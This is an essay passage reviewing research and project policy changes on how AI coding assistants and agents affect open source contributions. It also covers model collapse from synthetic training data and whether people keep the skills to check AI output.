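Stack Overflow lost most of its questions to chatbots, and Wikipedia lost some of its readers. Open source projects fared better at first. In three studies of GitHub Copilot, the assistant at the centre of the programmers' lawsuit, researchers found more activity in 2021 and 2022 in projects whose developers could use it. Developers learned in the same period that companies had trained on their code, so these results are evidence against an immediate fall in contributions. But the studies measured the effect of having Copilot, and that effect may have hidden a reaction to how GitHub and OpenAI made it.

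### What the first assistant changed

At launch, GitHub Copilot supported Python but not R, which people use for much of the same statistical work. The model behind Copilot could write R, so GitHub left R out for business reasons, not because of anything R projects had done. Yeverechyahu, Mayya and Oestreicher-Singer (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models on Open-Source Innovation*, used this choice as a natural experiment. They paired 1,187 Python packages with 1,187 R packages that had been about as active, then counted commits (saved changes to a project's code) from late 2019 until the release of ChatGPT, which gave R programmers an assistant too.

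After October 2021, Python packages received 28 to 40 per cent more commits than expected from a comparison with R packages. Comparing the same Python packages with their own history from 2016 to 2018 gave a smaller gain, of 20 to 27 per cent. Rust, which Copilot supported, also showed a gain over Haskell, which it did not support.

They sorted the Python and R commits in two ways. They checked whether each commit added a new function (a named block of code that does a particular job), and they had a language model read the programmer's description of the commit.

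| Kind of commit | Extra commits per package per quarter | Percentage increase |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a new function | 0.8 | 20% |
| Adds no new function | 6.0 | 49% |
| Described as new development | 1.5 | 21% |
| Described as maintenance | 2.3 | 30% |

The percentages are more informative than the counts, because common kinds of commits would increase more in number even if Copilot helped every kind equally. Maintenance grew more than new development on both measures. Yeverechyahu and colleagues worry that projects will put too little effort into new features, but extra maintenance is good for a knowledge commons because code that nobody repairs stops being useful.

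In *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development*, Song, Agarwal and Wen (2024) used private GitHub data on the share of each project's developers who used Copilot each month. They compared 4,491 active projects that used Copilot with 3,146 that did not. In projects that used it, accepted pull requests rose by 5.9 per cent. The number of people with an accepted pull request rose by 3.4 per cent, and each of them contributed slightly more.

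Coordination took longer. The average time from submitting a pull request to its acceptance rose by 8 per cent, and people wrote 6.5 per cent more comments on each one. Bug reports also increased, but only in proportion to the amount of new code.

The results differ a little between core developers, who can change a project's code directly, and outsiders, who need a core developer's approval. Accepted pull requests rose by 6.1 per cent for core developers and 5.4 per cent for outsiders, and coordination time rose by 6.7 and 5.3 per cent respectively. Song and colleagues conclude that core developers gained more, because their share of accepted pull requests, 83 per cent on average, rose by 5.4 percentage points. But increases of 6.1 and 5.4 per cent in accepted pull requests would raise that share by only about a tenth of a point. The researchers warn that the sizes of estimates from their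 separate regressions can't be compared, so it is unclear how much more core developers gained.

The number of outsiders who had a first pull request accepted in a project rose by nearly 10 per cent, so Copilot did not keep newcomers away, at least in those years.

The 5.9 per cent increase found with usage data is far below the 28 to 40 per cent found by comparing languages. In Song and colleagues' sample, about 20 per cent of core developers and 30 per cent of outsiders used Copilot. If a quarter of developers used it and did a quarter of the work, they would have had to more than double their commits to raise the total by 28 per cent, but do only about 24 per cent more work to raise it by 5.9 per cent. One estimate counts commits and the other pull requests, which may explain part of the gap. Python and Rust were also gaining users in those years, so some of the extra commits may have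 had nothing to do with Copilot.

None of this shows whether training itself discouraged anyone from contributing. Copilot's model was trained on R as well as Python, so if resentment had reduced contributions equally in both languages, comparing them would have missed the loss. Comparing Stack Overflow with its sister sites has the same limitation. The main results also don't separate copyleft projects from permissively licensed ones, although we would expect a difference if contributors were reacting to broken license terms.

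### Did core developers write less?

Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*. They studied 2,755 projects owned by Microsoft, whose employees had early access to Copilot, from July 2020 to July 2022. Pull requests rose 4.3 per cent in projects using languages Copilot supported, relative to projects in other languages. But for a given number of pull requests, contributors made 2.4 per cent more changes after submitting them, which the researchers take as a sign of poorer code.

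They also followed 1,699 individual contributors and classed the quarter who had made the most commits before Copilot as core. After Copilot, core contributors made 19 per cent fewer commits and reviewed 6.5 per cent more pull requests, while the least active quarter made 43.5 per cent more commits.

The paper gives a second figure for core contributors, a fall of 42.9 per cent in commits relative to other contributors. That figure is an error. The regression uses logarithms, so a coefficient *b* corresponds to a change of *e*^*b* − 1. The coefficient was −0.357, but Xu and colleagues left out the minus sign and calculated *e*^0.357 − 1, which is the size of an increase. The correct conversions are:

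| Comparison | Coefficient | Change in commits |
|---|---|---|
| Other contributors, against unsupported languages | 0.142 | +15% |
| Core contributors, against other contributors | −0.357 | −30% |
| Core contributors, against unsupported languages | −0.215 | −19% |

The last coefficient is the sum of the first two, and it agrees with the 19 per cent that the researchers report elsewhere.

The 19 per cent figure may also count some ordinary decline in activity as an effect of Copilot. People selected for having had a busy year tend to have a quieter one next, whatever tools they use, and the least active tend to become busier. The printed equation applies the same monthly changes to everyone and has no separate trend for core contributors in unsupported languages. The extra reviewing seems too small to explain the drop in commits, since each core contributor reviewed an estimated ten more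 pull requests a year and made 164 fewer commits.

Core contributors' pull requests did not fall in the same way, since the estimated difference from other contributors was close to zero. Song and colleagues measured accepted pull requests, so the two studies conflict less than their summaries suggest. In both studies, core developers reviewed more. Microsoft's projects also rely heavily on its employees, who cannot drop the work as easily as volunteers can.

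### When effort stopped filtering contributions

In 2022 Copilot suggested a few lines at a time to someone already writing code, whereas a coding agent can now produce a whole pull request from one sentence of instructions. The early studies are therefore a poor guide to what projects experience now, and much of the newer evidence comes from decisions that maintainers have announced.

The maintainers of Ghostty, a program for typing commands to a computer, began asking contributors in August 2025 to disclose any AI help, according to codenote's *How OSS Contribution Policies Changed in Response to AI Slop*. In January 2026 they reported roughly ten times as many bad pull requests as before. They barred AI submissions that did not address a problem the project had already agreed to fix, explaining that AI agents had removed the effort that used to filter contributions.

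The same problem affected reports of security flaws at curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Since April 2019, the project had paid people for finding vulnerabilities. It had confirmed 87 and spent more than $100,000. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) recounts why curl's author, Daniel Stenberg, ended the payments in January 2026. More than 15 per cent of reports had once been genuine, but from 2025 fewer than 5 per cent were. Stenberg blamed a surge in AI-generated reports and wanted to remove the reward for submitting made-up ones.

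Stenberg accepts some AI help. According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, he knows of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that led to corrections. Pull requests have not been a problem for curl either, because nobody reviews one until it has passed about 200 automatic checks. Stenberg also rejected charging reporters a deposit, which LeadDev says he considered contrary to the openness of open source.

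ESLint, a tool that finds mistakes in JavaScript code, stopped paying outside contributors in November 2026. It had paid them $51,180 since 2022, nearly half of it in 2025. ESLint's creator, Nicholas Zakas, writes in *Retiring the contributor pool* (2026) that the project had decided not to pay for work done mainly by AI, but its members could no longer tell which pull requests fit that description. Other people began accusing contributors of using AI and sent Zakas private warnings about particular accounts. He writes that "all of this took the joy out of the contributor pool" and that cost was not the reason for ending it.

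ESLint still accepts AI-written pull requests, although its *AI policy* limits them to problems the team has already agreed to address. It no longer has the contributor payments that helped it recruit people. Most first-time contributors had not heard of the payments, but the money attracted repeat contributions and introduced the project to many people who later joined the team. As with OpenStreetMap after Google Maps arrived, the effects of recruiting fewer people may not appear until existing members leave.

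GitHub has given all maintainers ways to limit contributions. By February 2026 they could restrict pull requests to approved collaborators or turn them off. In June GitHub let them cap how many pull requests an outsider may have open at once, and then let them restrict problem reports to collaborators. In October it added automatic exemptions for people with older accounts or a record of accepted work. GitHub explained, "The cost to create has dropped but the cost to review has not." It sells the tools that made contributions easier to create. Its director of open source programs called the growth in contributions a good thing in a blog post quoted by LeadDev.

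Few large projects have banned AI contributions outright. Chiang cites a website that tracks the AI policies of widely used infrastructure and of projects with at least 5,000 GitHub stars. On 20 November 2026 it listed 221 projects, 24 of which banned AI-generated contributions. Most of the others accepted them with conditions such as disclosure or human review. Codeberg's vote against largely AI-written projects was therefore unusual, at least compared with the policies of individual projects.

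Chiang argues that such limits reduce the volume of submissions but do little for security. The attackers behind the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm published malicious versions of open source software from accounts that other developers already trusted. Limits also exclude useful people. If only collaborators may open reports, a user who can't program but notices that the software fails on their computer can't report it in the project's tracker. Chiang would rather ask outsiders to help with reviewing and testing, and count that as contributing.

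These cases fit the explanation that a flood of low-quality submissions is wearing maintainers out. At curl, for example, the share of valid reports fell sharply. Stenberg, Zakas and GitHub did not give companies training on their code as a reason.

### Lost customers, closed code and finished hobbies

Tailwind CSS is the free toolkit for styling web pages that Koren and colleagues used as an example. In January 2026 its creator, Adam Wathan, explained why he would not make its documentation easier for AI systems to read. He said that visits to the documentation had fallen by about 40 per cent since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80 per cent, even though more people were using the toolkit. The company had laid off three quarters of its engineering team. Fewer visits meant that fewer people discovered the products that paid for the free work.

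Visits fell by 40 per cent, but revenue fell by 80 per cent. Revenue per visit therefore fell by about two thirds, which suggests a second cause. Tailwind sells ready-made parts for web pages, and an agent can now write those on request. AI may have replaced the paid product as well as keeping people from seeing the advertisement for it. Tailwind's toolkit is under the permissive MIT licence, so nobody was obliged to share adaptations.

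Cal.com, which makes appointment-scheduling software, closed its source code in April 2026, arguing that because AI tools can search for flaws, keeping code open is "like giving attackers the blueprints to the vault". It left a smaller version available under the MIT licence, without features such as team scheduling. Discourse, which makes forum software, disagreed publicly a few days later and kept its code open.

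Cal.com's stated reason concerns AI systems that read its code today, so it would apply even if no company had ever trained on that code. It may not be the only reason. Bleasel, who used to cite Cal.com as the model of an open, cheaper alternative to an established product, thinks such companies have the most to fear from competitors who rebuild a program with agents (*The value of open source*, 2026). The maker of tldraw, a drawing toolkit with public source code, raised a similar fear in February and suggested hiding its tests so that nobody could use them to direct an agent to rebuild the program. Its founder later said this was mostly a joke, and the tests stayed public.

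Even before coding agents existed, firms also closed their code because of how others used it. When cloud companies began selling hosted versions of Elastic's and Redis's software, both firms adopted licences that restricted the practice. Their grievance resembles the one about AI training, since large companies were profiting from shared work while giving little back. Both firms later returned to open source under the AGPL. This suggests that firms respond when others exploit their work, and that copyleft can bring them back if its terms cover the conduct they object to. The AGPL covers hosting but may not cover training.

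Hobbyists used decomp.dev to track their progress in reconstructing the source code of old video games, which could take a team years. AI agents became good at this work because a computer can check automatically whether the rebuilt program matches the original. In October 2026, 404 Media reported that the site was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work. The volunteers had lost their reason for working together, which is closer to the loss of pride that jmmv.dev described than to anger about a licence. The games also belonged to companies, so most volunteers had little basis for complaining that AI had ignored their own copyright.

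In these reports, the chardet dispute comes closest to a complaint about licences. Quips, in *AI Code is Hollowing Out Open Source*, quotes a GitHub user who asked why anyone would start contributing to chardet now that its maintainer had replaced all the earlier human work. The user expected that their own efforts "would be similarly disrespected at some future date". The maintainer, Dan Blanchard, had worked almost alone for years and instead hoped a permissive licence would attract people who avoid LGPL projects.

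Quips also argues that AI-written code weakens copyleft projects from within because copyleft licences depend on copyright and, as Asay pointed out, much of this code has none. Volunteers who chose a copyleft project for the licence's protection may then share less. The argument is plausible for code that nobody has edited, but human additions remain protected, and Quips offers no evidence that anyone has stopped contributing for this reason.

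### Whether code was ever the product

Bleasel disagrees with those who see no point in publishing code that an agent can rebuild within a week. He argues that copying open source code was always free, so its value must have come from elsewhere. He lists the trust that comes from being able to read a program, the ability to fix it, the community around it, hosting by its makers, and their knowledge. Anthropic bought Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, and OpenAI announced a deal for Astral, which makes Python tools. Either company could have copied the code for free, so in Bleasel's view they were paying for the people.

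Bleasel also cites vinext, a version of the web framework Next.js that the internet company Cloudflare rebuilt with AI agents. In vinext's first week, the company behind Next.js reported seven security flaws in it, and a security firm found 24. Cloudflare's agents check Next.js every day for changes to copy, so vinext still depends on the Next.js team. He thinks AI also makes free software more useful to ordinary people, because someone who can't program can now ask an agent to fix their own copy.

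The argument works best for a company that can sell hosting or expertise. It does not work for Tailwind, whose customers found its paid products by reading the documentation, and acquisitions help only a few projects. It also leaves out people who never sold anything, such as volunteers who published partly because the GPL would keep adaptations free. Bleasel agrees that licences now offer less protection, and he would not rely on one for much longer as the main barrier to a competitor.

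### What counts and striking cases leave out

Agents can inflate every common measure of activity. Depending on its setup, an agent may save the same change as one commit or as twenty. Even with early Copilot, commits rose by 28 to 40 per cent while new package versions rose by only 10 to 13 per cent. Much of the extra activity therefore did not lead to more frequent releases.

The number of pull requests is also an unreliable measure unless researchers count the accepted ones. Suppose a project receives 100 pull requests a month and accepts 60. Agents raise the number to 400, and the project accepts 70. Submissions have quadrupled, but accepted changes have risen by only 17 per cent. If each pull request takes half an hour to review, the maintainers' monthly review time has risen from 50 hours to 200.

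Counting new public projects has a similar problem. People can now have an agent write a program for a single use and publish it, and that program counts as much as a library thousands of companies rely on. The licences of new projects don't necessarily show what their owners think of copyleft either, because an agent may insert a common permissive licence unless someone asks for another.

Researchers also cannot easily subtract AI's contributions, because public records rarely identify them. *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* searched 14,785 GitHub projects in early 2024 for notes in which developers said they had used ChatGPT or Copilot. It found them in only 156 projects, about 1 per cent, and one project supplied 1,000 of the 1,292 notes. GitHub's private data, by contrast, showed Copilot users in 5,687 of the 9,244 projects in Song and colleagues' initial sample for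 2021 and 2022. The samples differ, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

The same researchers examined 151 projects in which developers disclosed using AI and found no general rise in the rate at which developers rewrote new code soon after adding it. This is some evidence against a broad decline in quality, but the data predate the widespread use of agents and cover only projects where AI use was disclosed.

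Announcements that a project is closing or restricting contributions make the news because they are unusual. Projects that carry on as before do not announce it, so the number of well-known closures cannot show how common closures are. Large projects also attract more careless submissions than small ones and are more likely to make the news when they restrict submissions. To estimate how often AI leads projects to close or restrict contributions, researchers would have to choose a list of projects first and then follow all of them, including those that change nothing.

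Even a complete list of closures would miss some of the people who matter most to the argument about copyleft. Owners and maintainers write the announcements and cite the problems that forced them to act, but a volunteer who objects to AI training can stop contributing without anyone announcing it. Stenberg, Zakas and Wathan did not blame training, which is good evidence about their own decisions but weak evidence about the motives of contributors who left without explanation.

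## Whether future AI models need new public contributions

If volunteers stop contributing, AI companies can still train on their copies of what has already been published. If future models need only that material, a fall in contributions would hurt the people who use the commons but would hardly affect the models. If future models also need new contributions, companies that discourage contributors are reducing their own supply of training data.

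According to *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data*, the study of Unsplash's photographers, a large stock of old data is enough for many uses but goes out of date where the world keeps changing. Its example is a collection of photos of New York. Pictures from more neighbourhoods and angles add variety, but only new pictures can show the skyline after a new building replaces an old one. Similarly, a model can learn how to sort a list from code written in 2010, but it can't learn about a library released last month from that code.

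### How model collapse works

Companies could make up for a decline in public contributions by having models write new training text. The main worry is model collapse, in which successive generations of models lose quality and variety because they train mostly on the output of earlier ones.

Suppose a collection holds 1,000 answers about calendars, and only one explains an unusual leap-year rule. A model that learns the collection perfectly will give the rule in one answer out of 1,000 on average. If it writes 1,000 new answers, the chance that none of them contains the rule is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. If the next model trains only on these answers, it can't learn a rule they leave out. When each later model is trained the same way, the chance that the rule has disappeared rises to about 73 per cent after five generations and 84 per cent after ten. Every model in this example learns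 perfectly, so the loss comes from chance alone.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues proved that this process eventually leaves a single answer repeated over and over. Real models also add mistakes of their own. To see the combined effect, the researchers further trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. They had it continue each passage, trained the next model on the continuations, and repeated the process. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model wrote about church architecture. The model nine generations later listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

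The damage was much smaller when the researchers mixed a random 10 per cent of the original text into each generation's training data. Models trained without that text still learned part of the task.

### Keeping the original text

AI companies do not delete their old data each time they train a model. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of keeping old data by training series of small language models, with 9 million to 125 million weights, on simple children's stories. The models made more and more errors when the stories written by each generation replaced the earlier data, but later models did as well as the first or better when those stories were added to it.

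The researchers also worked out the mathematics for a much simpler kind of model, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. If the first model's error is 1 and each generation's data replace the last, every generation adds the same error again, so the total after *n* generations is *n*. If the data accumulate instead, the newest data make up only 1/*n* of the collection, so their random noise shifts the model by 1/*n* as much. Error is measured in squares, so generation *n* adds at most 1/*n*². The total is therefore at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds about 1.64, however many generations follow.

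| Generations | Old data replaced | Old data replaced by ever larger synthetic sets | Old data kept (upper limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.6 |

The middle column shows that producing more synthetic text slows the decline but does not stop it. In the calendar example, keeping the old answers prevents the leap-year rule from disappearing. If the first model's 1,000 new answers all omit the rule, its share falls to one in 2,000, but the next model can still learn it.

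The language experiment was an easy test because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "original" stories at a kindergarten reading level. The stories contained little of the rare material that model collapse threatens most. In an experiment with pictures of faces, keeping the old data preserved the main differences between them, but details such as glasses seemed to disappear.

Researchers still disagree, partly because they define "model collapse" differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. When an image model's error doubled and then levelled off, one team called this collapse because the error had risen, while another disagreed because it had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues expect companies to avoid a catastrophic decline because companies keep their old data and filter what they add. But the researchers think models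 will lose some rare material, and they don't know how much. Schaeffer also worked on the 2024 experiments, so the two papers are not independent.

Later theory partly supports both sides. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that keeping the original data can prevent collapse even as its share of the total shrinks towards zero. But the proof relies on certain statistical assumptions, and without them collapse can happen arbitrarily fast. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on too much accumulated synthetic data does worse than one trained on real data alone. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that synthetic data can stop a model from improving with more data, even when only 0.1 per cent of the total is synthetic. These results are compatible, because a model's error can stay within a limit and still be higher than it would have been with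 more human text.

Most of the remedies in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) involve keeping enough real data in the training mix or filtering out synthetic text. Companies can do this with the data they already have. But the experiments on these remedies test whether models retain what earlier models learned about an unchanging world, so they can't show how much models lose when nobody writes about what has changed.

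### Fewer questions, better models

The decline of Stack Overflow is a rough test of whether AI models need new public contributions. The number of questions posted there each month fell by about 99 per cent between ChatGPT's release and September 2026. If coding models needed a steady supply of new questions and answers to improve, their progress should have slowed.

AI progress has not slowed. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes about half the time. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. A year later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026)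 updated METR's measurements. The update added much longer tasks and found that models were still improving exponentially where answers can be checked, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The individual figures are uncertain because there are few very long tasks. The margin of error for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, but even 5.3 hours would have been about five times the figure from a year earlier.

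The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that those taking people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A model's time horizon could therefore rise from three minutes to 30 with little improvement. But above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length, so the unevenness can't explain the growth from one hour to about 12.

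Models did not need a continuing flow of Stack Overflow questions to get better at programming. But Stack Overflow is only one part of the commons. Developers kept publishing code, documentation and bug reports, and early AI tools led them to publish more code. Models might have improved more slowly if those contributions had stopped too.

### What replaced the questions

Much of the improvement in models' coding came from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A model attempts a programming problem many times, and training software tests each attempt and adjusts the model's weights to make successful approaches more likely. This can teach a model things that nobody has written down. Newsroom America credits reinforcement learning with driving gains in coding and mathematics.

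Many of the tasks still come from the commons. SWE-bench, a well-known test of coding models, consists of 2,294 real problems from 12 open source Python projects. A model must fix each problem, and the project's tests show whether it has succeeded. AI developers can build practice tasks in the same way. A project with careful tests would then be useful to AI companies even if they never train on its code.

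Synthetic text is another replacement. For *It's All Training* (2026), researchers at the French company PleIAs and several universities used AI models to turn 58,698 Wikipedia articles, about 80 million tokens, into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, answers and reasoning. A small model trained on this text scored 16 to 17 percentage points higher on multiple-choice tests, and 11 to 14 points higher on open-ended ones, than identical models trained on English Wikipedia or on educational documents. But it lagged well behind similar-sized models from other developers on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web.

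The small model depended on much more human writing than the volunteers' articles, because the AI models that produced the synthetic text had learned from huge amounts of it. The experiment therefore shows that companies can make much better use of the stock, but it doesn't show that 58,698 articles are enough.

Companies also get new human material in ways that bypass the commons:

- They pay programmers, doctors and other experts to write and grade answers.
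- They train on their users' sessions. OpenAI, for example, has used consumers' ChatGPT conversations unless people opted out.
- They buy access to archives, as OpenAI did with Stack Overflow and Google with Reddit.

A user's session with a coding agent can be more informative than a forum post, since it may show which suggestion failed and what finally worked. Shumailov and colleagues predicted that records of people's real interactions with AI would become more valuable as synthetic text spread. But most of these records are held privately by one company, whereas a question on Stack Overflow helped other programmers and every company that trained on the site. The largest AI companies could therefore keep improving their models after public contributions stop, while universities, small firms and open projects such as BigCode would be left with ageing public data.

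### New libraries, rare languages and facts without tests

Practising on checkable tasks works less well when a model lacks the information it needs. A model that has never seen a new library's commands may have to guess their names. *RustEvo²*, a 2025 study by Liang and colleagues, tested models on 588 changes to libraries for the programming language Rust. Models succeeded on 56.1 per cent of tasks involving changes made before their training data ended, but only 32.5 per cent of those involving later changes. Letting the models look up documentation raised their success on the newer changes by 13.5 per cent on average.

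Those models are now more than a year out of date, and today's coding agents can read a library's source code, run a program and correct their mistakes. That probably narrows the gap considerably. But agents still need someone to publish and explain the code. Models may therefore need far fewer new contributions than they used to, a few good pages by the maintainers instead of thousands of forum answers. Those maintainers are also the people who lose income or readers when agents read the documentation on users' behalf, as Tailwind's makers did.

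Some faults appear only when people use a library in ways its makers did not expect, and an account of one can save others days of work. Neha Sharma found that unusual questions on Stack Overflow declined less than common ones, but she told Knowledge at Wharton that routine questions generate the site's traffic. Models most need the unusual questions, but a site that receives only those may not attract enough people to answer them.

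Synthetic training data is easier to check for rare programming languages than for human languages with few speakers. Researchers have had models translate Python functions and their tests into less common languages such as Lua and OCaml, then kept only the translations that passed the tests. This produces reliable training material that no volunteer has written. Text in human languages can't be tested this way. A model can write any amount of text in a language with few speakers, but only those speakers can tell whether it sounds natural. Only about 20 per cent of the synthetic collection in *It's All Training* is in languages other than English, mostly a handful of European ones.

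Facts about the world can't come from practice either. No computer test will reveal who won a local election or how a hospital changed its procedures, so someone has to find out and publish it. The researchers who built the synthetic collection had to add 130 documents, partly to cover events too recent for its Wikipedia articles. If Wikipedia declined, people could still supply such facts through news reports and official records, but most news is under ordinary copyright, and models would have no volunteer-checked summary to learn from.

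It is also hard for AI models to practise work that calls for judgement, because software can't easily score it. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

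### Training without copyleft code

AI companies could avoid the dispute over copyleft by leaving copyleft material out of their training data, as BigCode did with code. According to Hughes and colleagues, BigCode kept 6.4 of the 102 terabytes collected from GitHub, though part of the reduction came from removing duplicates and very large files. On a range of coding tests, its StarCoder model, which has 15.5 billion weights, matched or beat OpenAI's code-cushman-001, which may have been the model behind GitHub Copilot.

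BigCode's model therefore reached the level of an early commercial assistant without training on copyleft code. But OpenAI's model was already old in 2023, and the two models differed in size and training as well as in data. BigCode didn't train a second StarCoder with copyleft code included, which would have shown how much performance was lost by leaving it out. The loss is probably largest in areas where much of the code is copyleft, such as operating systems.

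The Common Pile, released in 2025, applied a similar rule to text. It contains eight terabytes from 30 sources, all in the public domain or under open licences. Two models trained on it, with 7 billion weights each, performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which were trained on unlicensed text with similar computing power. This suggests a developer can build a respectable small model without unlicensed material. Nobody has shown that the same holds for the largest models, which need far more text.

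The Common Pile includes share-alike material from Wikipedia and Stack Exchange, so it is not a test of leaving out copyleft text. Developers who train only on openly licensed work rely on the commons more than those who use whatever they can find on the web. If contributions fall, the developers who have tried hardest to respect licences will have the least other material to use.

These results also mean that contributors have less bargaining power. If a company can build a good coding model without copyleft code, its contributors can't gain much by withholding it. But the company would also lose little by respecting their wishes, and doing so would remove the cause of the training effect.

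### Sites that shut out crawlers

Models can also lose access to new text even if people keep writing it. Websites can use a file called robots.txt to ask certain crawlers to stay away. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined 14,000 web domains that had supplied major AI training collections. In about a year, site owners had used these files to close off at least 5 per cent of the text in C4, a widely used collection of web pages, and at least 28 per cent of the text from its most important and best maintained sources. Terms of service also restricted crawling of 45 per cent of the collection.

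Restrictions have since become easier to impose. In July 2025 Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites. Crawlers can ignore a request in a robots.txt file, but Cloudflare can refuse to send them the page. *It's All Training* cites site owners' countermeasures as one reason most AI developers now use more varied sources, including synthetic text.

Site owners and contributors are often different people. A forum's owner can block crawlers while its members keep posting, and the commons loses nothing because people can still read and reuse the posts. Restrictions could even help keep contributors, if some would otherwise leave because companies train on their work. Conversely, Stack Overflow sold access to its answers while some of the people who had written them were trying to delete them.

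Blocking crawlers mainly limits access to new material, because companies keep the copies they made earlier. It also affects some developers more than others. A large company can pay for access or collect its users' conversations, while academic researchers often depend on free public web archives, which can have gaps when sites block crawlers.

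## Whether people can still check AI if public contribution falls

AI models may keep improving without many new public contributions, but checking them may become harder. Checking takes skill, references that the AI did not produce, and evidence of where the AI goes wrong, and the knowledge commons has helped with all three. Programmers have learned by asking, answering and reviewing in public, researchers have built tests of AI from that material, and anyone could read the questions to see what people were struggling with.

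### Learning with and without AI

The model of knowledge collapse assumes that people learn less when an AI gives them good advice. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested a similar idea with 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs. Half of them, chosen at random, had access to a chat assistant that could write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

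The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. That is about 15 per cent of the total, though Shen and Tamkin call it a 17 per cent difference. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but chance could explain that. Scores differed most on debugging questions, which test the skill closest to checking an AI's code. Programmers without the assistant ran into more errors, and Shen and Tamkin think they learned by fixing them.

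Scores within the AI group varied widely with how people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
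| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The group without AI averaged about 65 per cent, so half of these AI users did roughly as well or better. But they chose their own approach, and those who asked about concepts may have been keener to learn from the start. Anthropic, where Shen and Tamkin did the research, acknowledges that these patterns don't establish cause and that a quiz taken minutes later can't measure long-term skill.

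Other experiments have had mixed results on whether AI use harms later performance. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 585 people worked on fraction problems. After the researchers took the AI away, people who had used it solved 71 per cent of the remaining problems, compared with 77 per cent for those who had never had it. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no harm, and less educated participants did slightly better after using AI. Its follow-up questions were about the task people had just finished, which is an easier test than solving new problems.

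These three experiments compared using AI with having no AI, not with using a commons. *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports a closer comparison. Management consultants were randomly assigned to do data science tasks with either ChatGPT or resources such as Google and Stack Overflow, and each group was trained to use its tools. The ChatGPT group did much better on the tasks, by 49 percentage points on the coding one. But when the consultants later answered technical questions without ChatGPT, the two groups did about equally well, so a few hours of searching resources like Stack Overflow taught them no more than a few hours with ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group was also worse at predicting which problems ChatGPT could solve, which people need to know when deciding what to check.

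These experiments covered a few hours of looking things up, and none measured how years of answering strangers' questions affect a person's skill. Studies have measured AI's short-term effects on learning, but their results conflict. The claim that a smaller commons would leave people less able to check AI is an inference. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that it is hard to test because experiments can measure learning only in small groups, while AI companies' usage data cover huge numbers of people but don't show what they learned.

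Competitions that ban AI may help. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) linked the public practice records of 10,419 competitive programmers to the entry lists of two supervised contests that banned AI. The patterns suggest that the qualifying rounds admitted people who used AI alongside practice and screened out those who used it instead of practice. The study was possible only because the programmers had practised on a public site.

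### Doctors who worked without AI again

Colonoscopy offers a comparison with people who already have the skill. Doctors look for growths in the bowel, and AI can highlight suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. These doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of procedures before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent of the procedures they did without AI afterwards.

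Critics doubt that the doctors lost skill. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the patients in the before and after periods differed in ways that affect detection, and the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas found per procedure did not fall significantly.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period of AI use. The doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more in 29.7 per cent of procedures before AI, 31.5 per cent with it and 30.0 per cent after its use ended. Among the six experienced doctors, the margin of error excludes a fall as large as the one in the Polish study, although the two studies used different criteria for counting growths. The result for the seven less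 experienced doctors is weaker, because three of them did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

The Norwegian result suggests that experts can use AI for some months without losing their skill. It is less reassuring about people who are learning something for the first time, like Shen and Tamkin's programmers, because they may never learn to find errors.

### Fewer computing students

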